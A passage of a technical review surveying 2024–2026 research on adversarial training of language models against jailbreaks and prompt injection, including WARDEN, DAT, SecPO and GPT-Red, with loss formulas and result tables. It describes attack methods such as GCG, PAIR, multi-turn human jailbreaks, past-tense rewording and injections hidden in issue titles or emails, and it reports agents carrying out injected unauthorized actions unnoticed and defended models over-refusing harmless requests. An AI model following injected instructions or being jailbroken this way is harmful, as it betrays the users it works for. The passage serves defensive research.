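CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch, so a few requests that still break the model may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks and change only the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, minimizes the worst average loss that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the new weights stay within a KL divergence of $\eta$ from equal weights. For a batch of $B$ examples with adversarial losses $L_i$, this becomes

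$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\eta + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

WARDEN weights each example in the update in proportion to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$, where $L_i$ is the example's loss, $\lambda$ controls how uneven the weights are, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the example with loss 3 gets 29% of the weight when $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10 and 71% when it is 1. One variant of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and another solves for the best $\lambda$ in every batch.

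The table gives, as percentages, the average success rate over four tests (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG) and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that were answered.

| Model and base method | Success: base | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ | Answered: base | Learned $\lambda$ | Solved $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.00 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
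| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 38.63 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 19.75 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.25 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.13 | 1.25 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

The clearest gain is for CAPO on Mistral, where solving for $\lambda$ halved the attack success rate with little change in refusals. On Llama 3, learning $\lambda$ reduced CAT's rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues trained the 6.25% baseline themselves. A publicly released CAT model for Llama 3 scored 1.25% in the same tests and answered 85% of the harmless requests, so the improvement over that model is smaller. On Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN refused about half the harmless requests.

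These tests again used 40 HarmBench requests. The average success rate against CAT on Mistral fell from 10.00% to 5.62%, mostly because GCG succeeded on seven requests instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The consistent improvement across models is better evidence than any single figure. However, poorly chosen weights can do harm. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, the average success rate against CAPO on Mistral was 53.6%, higher than without reweighting.

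Zhang and colleagues caution that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training. They did not test PAIR, which had succeeded on 77.5% of requests to the Mistral model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT.

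## Limits of continuous training and the return to text attacks, 2026

Continuous adversarial training protects a model against requests close to those it trains on, but people can word a harmful request in many other ways. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack safety-trained models over several turns of conversation. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, although the reported success rates of automated attacks on the same defences were below 10%. Hu and colleagues point to even simpler failures, in which a model complies when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language.

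### A thorough search around too few examples

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing the loss a developer wants to minimize with the loss training can minimize. The developer wants to minimize the population robust risk, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$, which is the worst-case loss averaged over all the requests and harmful answers that occur in natural language. Training averages over a finite dataset instead. The trained model can fail because the search for the worst perturbation around a request missed it, or because the dataset contained nothing like the request an attacker uses. CAT, latent adversarial training and MixAT mainly improve the search.

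The dataset might contain a command to explain how to counterfeit money. Gradient steps move the command's embeddings toward nearby vectors that make the harmful answer more likely. These steps are unlikely to turn the command into a question about how people used to counterfeit money, because that question has different words and a different number of tokens.

Allowing larger perturbations does not solve this problem. When Hu and colleagues retrained CAT as a baseline, they limited the perturbation only by the number of steps (20), not by its size. They then tested Llama 3 8B models on 100 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates and the score for answering the harmless requests in XSTest, both in per cent. "Random edits" are 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. "Sampled prompts" are fluent texts from a diffusion language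 model. The MixAT model is the version also trained on GCG attacks.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Sampled prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
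| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Against CAT, GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests, but the sampled prompts succeeded on 88%. Against MixAT, the sampled prompts succeeded on 77%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to MixAT's use of attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. That can only be part of the reason, because MixAT also trains on fluent persuasive rewrites, though these cover only a narrow range of the ways to phrase a request.

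### Working backwards from the harmful answer

An ordinary chat model writes an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can also start with an answer and propose prompts that might have led to it. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) uses this ability to enlarge the training set:

1. For each of 100 harmful requests, take the beginning of a compliant answer and have LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, sample 1,000 prompts for it.
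2. Run the model that needs protection on every prompt, score its responses with an automatic judge, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request.
3. Apply CAT to these 1,600 prompts. A penalty on harmless conversations keeps the model's output close to the original model's.

The prompts that Hu and colleagues sampled to attack Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models, far more often than GCG's prompts did. The weaknesses they exploit are therefore not all specific to Llama 3 8B.

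Hu and colleagues prove that the risk measured on sampled prompts, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$, is close to the population risk if the diffusion model is accurate:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the maximum size of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and sampled prompts for a harmful answer. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of prompts. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks would differ by at most 1. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results, because nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, the filter in step 2 changes the distribution of the prompts, and Hu and colleagues removed the cutoffs that would have bounded the loss.

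With DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 77% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. These comparisons favour DAT because the deciding attack samples prompts the same way DAT's training does. Against GCG, PAIR and random edits on Llama 3, DAT did about as well as CAT. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivated the method. No other group appears to have replicated the results yet.

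In the ablation without embedding perturbations, training on the sampled prompts reduced the success rate of new sampled prompts to 23%, but random edits still succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the perturbations reduced the success rate of random edits to zero and that of GCG from 20% to 8%. Varied text and perturbed embeddings therefore protect against different attacks, and training needs to include both.

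The quality of the sampled prompts also matters. Increasing their number from one to 16 per request lowered the success rate of sampled prompts from 54% to 22%. But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, the rate was 61%, worse than with a single good one. (The 22% comes from a model that answered slightly fewer harmless requests than the one in the table.)

DAT lowered Llama 3's XSTest score from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same score as CAT, and Qwen's from 74.8% to 46.4%. Dékány and colleagues had measured 98.0% for the original Llama 3 8B, so the two groups' scores are not comparable. Hu and colleagues show that DAT can keep compliance near the original model's level while matching the robustness of earlier methods. This is a modest achievement because they measured that robustness against sampled prompts, which broke the earlier methods on 77% to 94% of requests.

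### Instructions hidden in data

Other researchers returned to text attacks because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In one incident, a coding agent read the specially written title of a GitHub issue and ran the attacker's code.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent facing a prompt injection must ignore the injected task and still complete the user's. Refusing is not a solution, since the user has done nothing wrong. The paper also reports that tests with fixed attacks overstate how well defences work. On a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

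Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, started from Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on injections made from fixed templates. Meta-SecAlign inserts a second, unrelated instruction into the data accompanying the user's instruction. The preferred answer $y_w$ follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer $y_l$ follows the inserted one. The trained models did very well against fixed templates, but adaptive attacks broke them on 85% to 95% of test examples.

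### A language model as the attacker

Chen and colleagues replaced the templates with injections that a language model optimizes during training. They adapted the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR. For each training example, eight separate searches run for 30 rounds:

1. In the first round, each search fills a different template with the instruction to be injected. In later rounds, an attacker model proposes a new version after reading the recent attempts, the responses and the judge's advice.
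2. The current version of the model in training responds to all eight candidates.
3. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injected instruction.

After 240 attempts, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training example, whether or not it succeeded. The model then trains on the batch, and the next batch's searches run against the updated model.

Adversarial training of Llama 3.1 8B on 19,157 examples took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest gradient-based token searches take about one GPU-minute per example, which comes to 319 GPU-hours for the same data. The totals are close, and the 288 hours exclude the attacker and judge, which were paid Google models. The settings above imply that the search sent them roughly nine million queries. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer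 this search to a gradient-based one. A better reason is that gradient-based attacks tend to produce gibberish, which a filter can catch, while a language model writes readable injections.

### The contribution of the attacks and of the loss

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with the undefended original, $\pi_0$. Both losses have the form

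$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with the injection. In DPO, the original model also receives the injected input, so $x_{\text{ref}} = x_{\text{inj}}$. In SecPO (secure preference optimization), it receives the input without the injection. The original model's answer to the clean input is what an ideal defended model would produce, so SecPO no longer ties the new model to insecure behaviour.

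Suppose the injection fools the original model, which gives the good answer a log-probability of −60 and the bad one −20. On the clean input, it gives them −20 and −80. The model in training now gives them −30 and −50 on the injected input. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in the large brackets is 6 for DPO and −4 for SecPO. The DPO loss is only 0.002 because the model has already improved greatly on the original, so training on this example almost stops. The SecPO loss is 4.0, so training continues. In general, SecPO gives more weight than DPO to the examples whose injections most mislead the original model.

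The table shows the effect of each change separately. The figures are attack success rates in per cent on SEP, a test of whether models obey instructions placed in data. The genetic search and TAP had 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, which trains a small attacker model by reinforcement learning, had ten.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: templates, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO | Qwen3.6 27B: templates, DPO | Stored attacks, DPO | Stored attacks, SecPO |
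|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Fixed templates | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

On Llama, adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Under the genetic search, it lowered the success rate by 60 points, and the new loss lowered it by another 17. On Qwen, the new loss contributed more than adversarial training, 48 points compared with 33. Chen and colleagues did not run these three attacks on a model trained with templates and the SecPO loss, so it is unclear how much the loss would help without stronger training attacks.

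Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen models on stored injections that the search had optimized against Llama. This took seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours, and required no new attacks. Stored attacks had often given disappointing results in earlier work, including the MixAT experiments. The SecPO results show that stored attacks can transfer to a larger model, but Chen and colleagues did not run the full search on Qwen, so we don't know how much better fresh attacks would have been.

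The protection extended to agents that use tools, although the training data contained no tool-use tasks. On 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test of agents handling email, travel bookings and similar work, the genetic search succeeded on seven, compared with 63 against Meta-SecAlign. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in another agent test, the model also completed the user's task, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

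### Attackers with too few ideas

A language model that attacks in the training loop may keep repeating one successful trick. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained on stored PAIR jailbreaks resisted PAIR but did much worse against other attacks, including AutoDAN and TAP. This training cut attack success rates by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% when the jailbreaks came from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. SecPO's injections also came from PAIR, yet its models resisted TAP. The varied starting templates may have helped, or learning to ignore injected instructions may generalize more easily than learning to recognize harmful requests.

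He and colleagues reward their attacker for succeeding and for using strategies that its earlier attacks did not cover. They collect the attacks against a frozen model, then train the defender to check each action against the user's task. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time against one model trained this way and 3.8% against another.

In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trains the attacker and the defender together, rewarding the attacker for valid attacks that work and the defender for resisting them and finishing its original task. In a controlled experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker was also learning than when it was a fixed model, even one that could query the defender and refine its attacks. An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the full version trains the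 attacker against many defenders.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This result doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker that uses different methods. GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89% on difficult attacks and scenarios that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, so most research groups could not use the method.

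### An inconclusive test of embedding perturbations

Before settling on text attacks, Chen and colleagues tried a continuous version that needed less compute. They added ten trainable vectors to each injection, either in random gaps, between two sentences, or at its end. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The researchers adjusted them with five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injected instruction, then trained the model with DPO. The table shows results, in per cent, for the six resulting versions of Llama 3.1 8B and for ordinary training on templates. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and SEP utility measures the quality of answers when there is no attack.

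| Training | Success of fixed-template attacks | MMLU-Pro | SEP utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 1.8 | 46.7 | 55.9 |
| Random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| Random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 57.0 |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 57.8 |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 50.0 |

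None of the six did better than training on templates alone, so Chen and colleagues dropped the approach. But they tested these models only with fixed templates, which are a poor measure of robustness to adaptive attacks. The model trained on templates alone has the best score in the table, yet the genetic search broke it on 89.1% of examples. Adversarial training on text with DPO raised the success rate of fixed templates to 2.3%, slightly worse than two of the embedding versions, but cut the genetic search's success rate to 29.2%. Chen and colleagues would have rejected that method too if they had judged it by fixed templates alone. The loss of ability after ten steps is stronger evidence against the embedding versions.

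CAT reduced the success of real text attacks in jailbreak experiments, and the weaker test attacks may explain much of the apparent disagreement. The tasks also differ. A chat model can resist many jailbreaks by refusing odd-looking inputs, and CAT models do refuse many harmless requests. An agent that did the same would resist injections only by becoming less useful. In the table, the extra steps lowered both the attack success rate and the model's usefulness for every placement, which is consistent with this explanation.

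The loss may be another reason, because DPO keeps the model close to its insecure original. Chen and colleagues did not combine embedding perturbations with the SecPO loss, which reduced attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 when they added it to text attacks. The perturbations also differed from CAT's, which move the embedding of every token in a request. These experiments left the injection's own words unchanged and adjusted ten extra vectors. The gradient steps may also have been too small. The learning rate was 0.0005, compared with 0.1 for Hu and colleagues, although the two settings are not strictly comparable.

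The loss and the choice of test attacks seem the most likely explanations, because Chen and colleagues' results show that both matter a great deal. In the DAT ablation, embedding perturbations stopped attacks that training on varied text alone did not, which is another reason to keep using them. A fairer test would perturb every word of the stored injections, train with the SecPO loss, and then attack the model with the genetic search.
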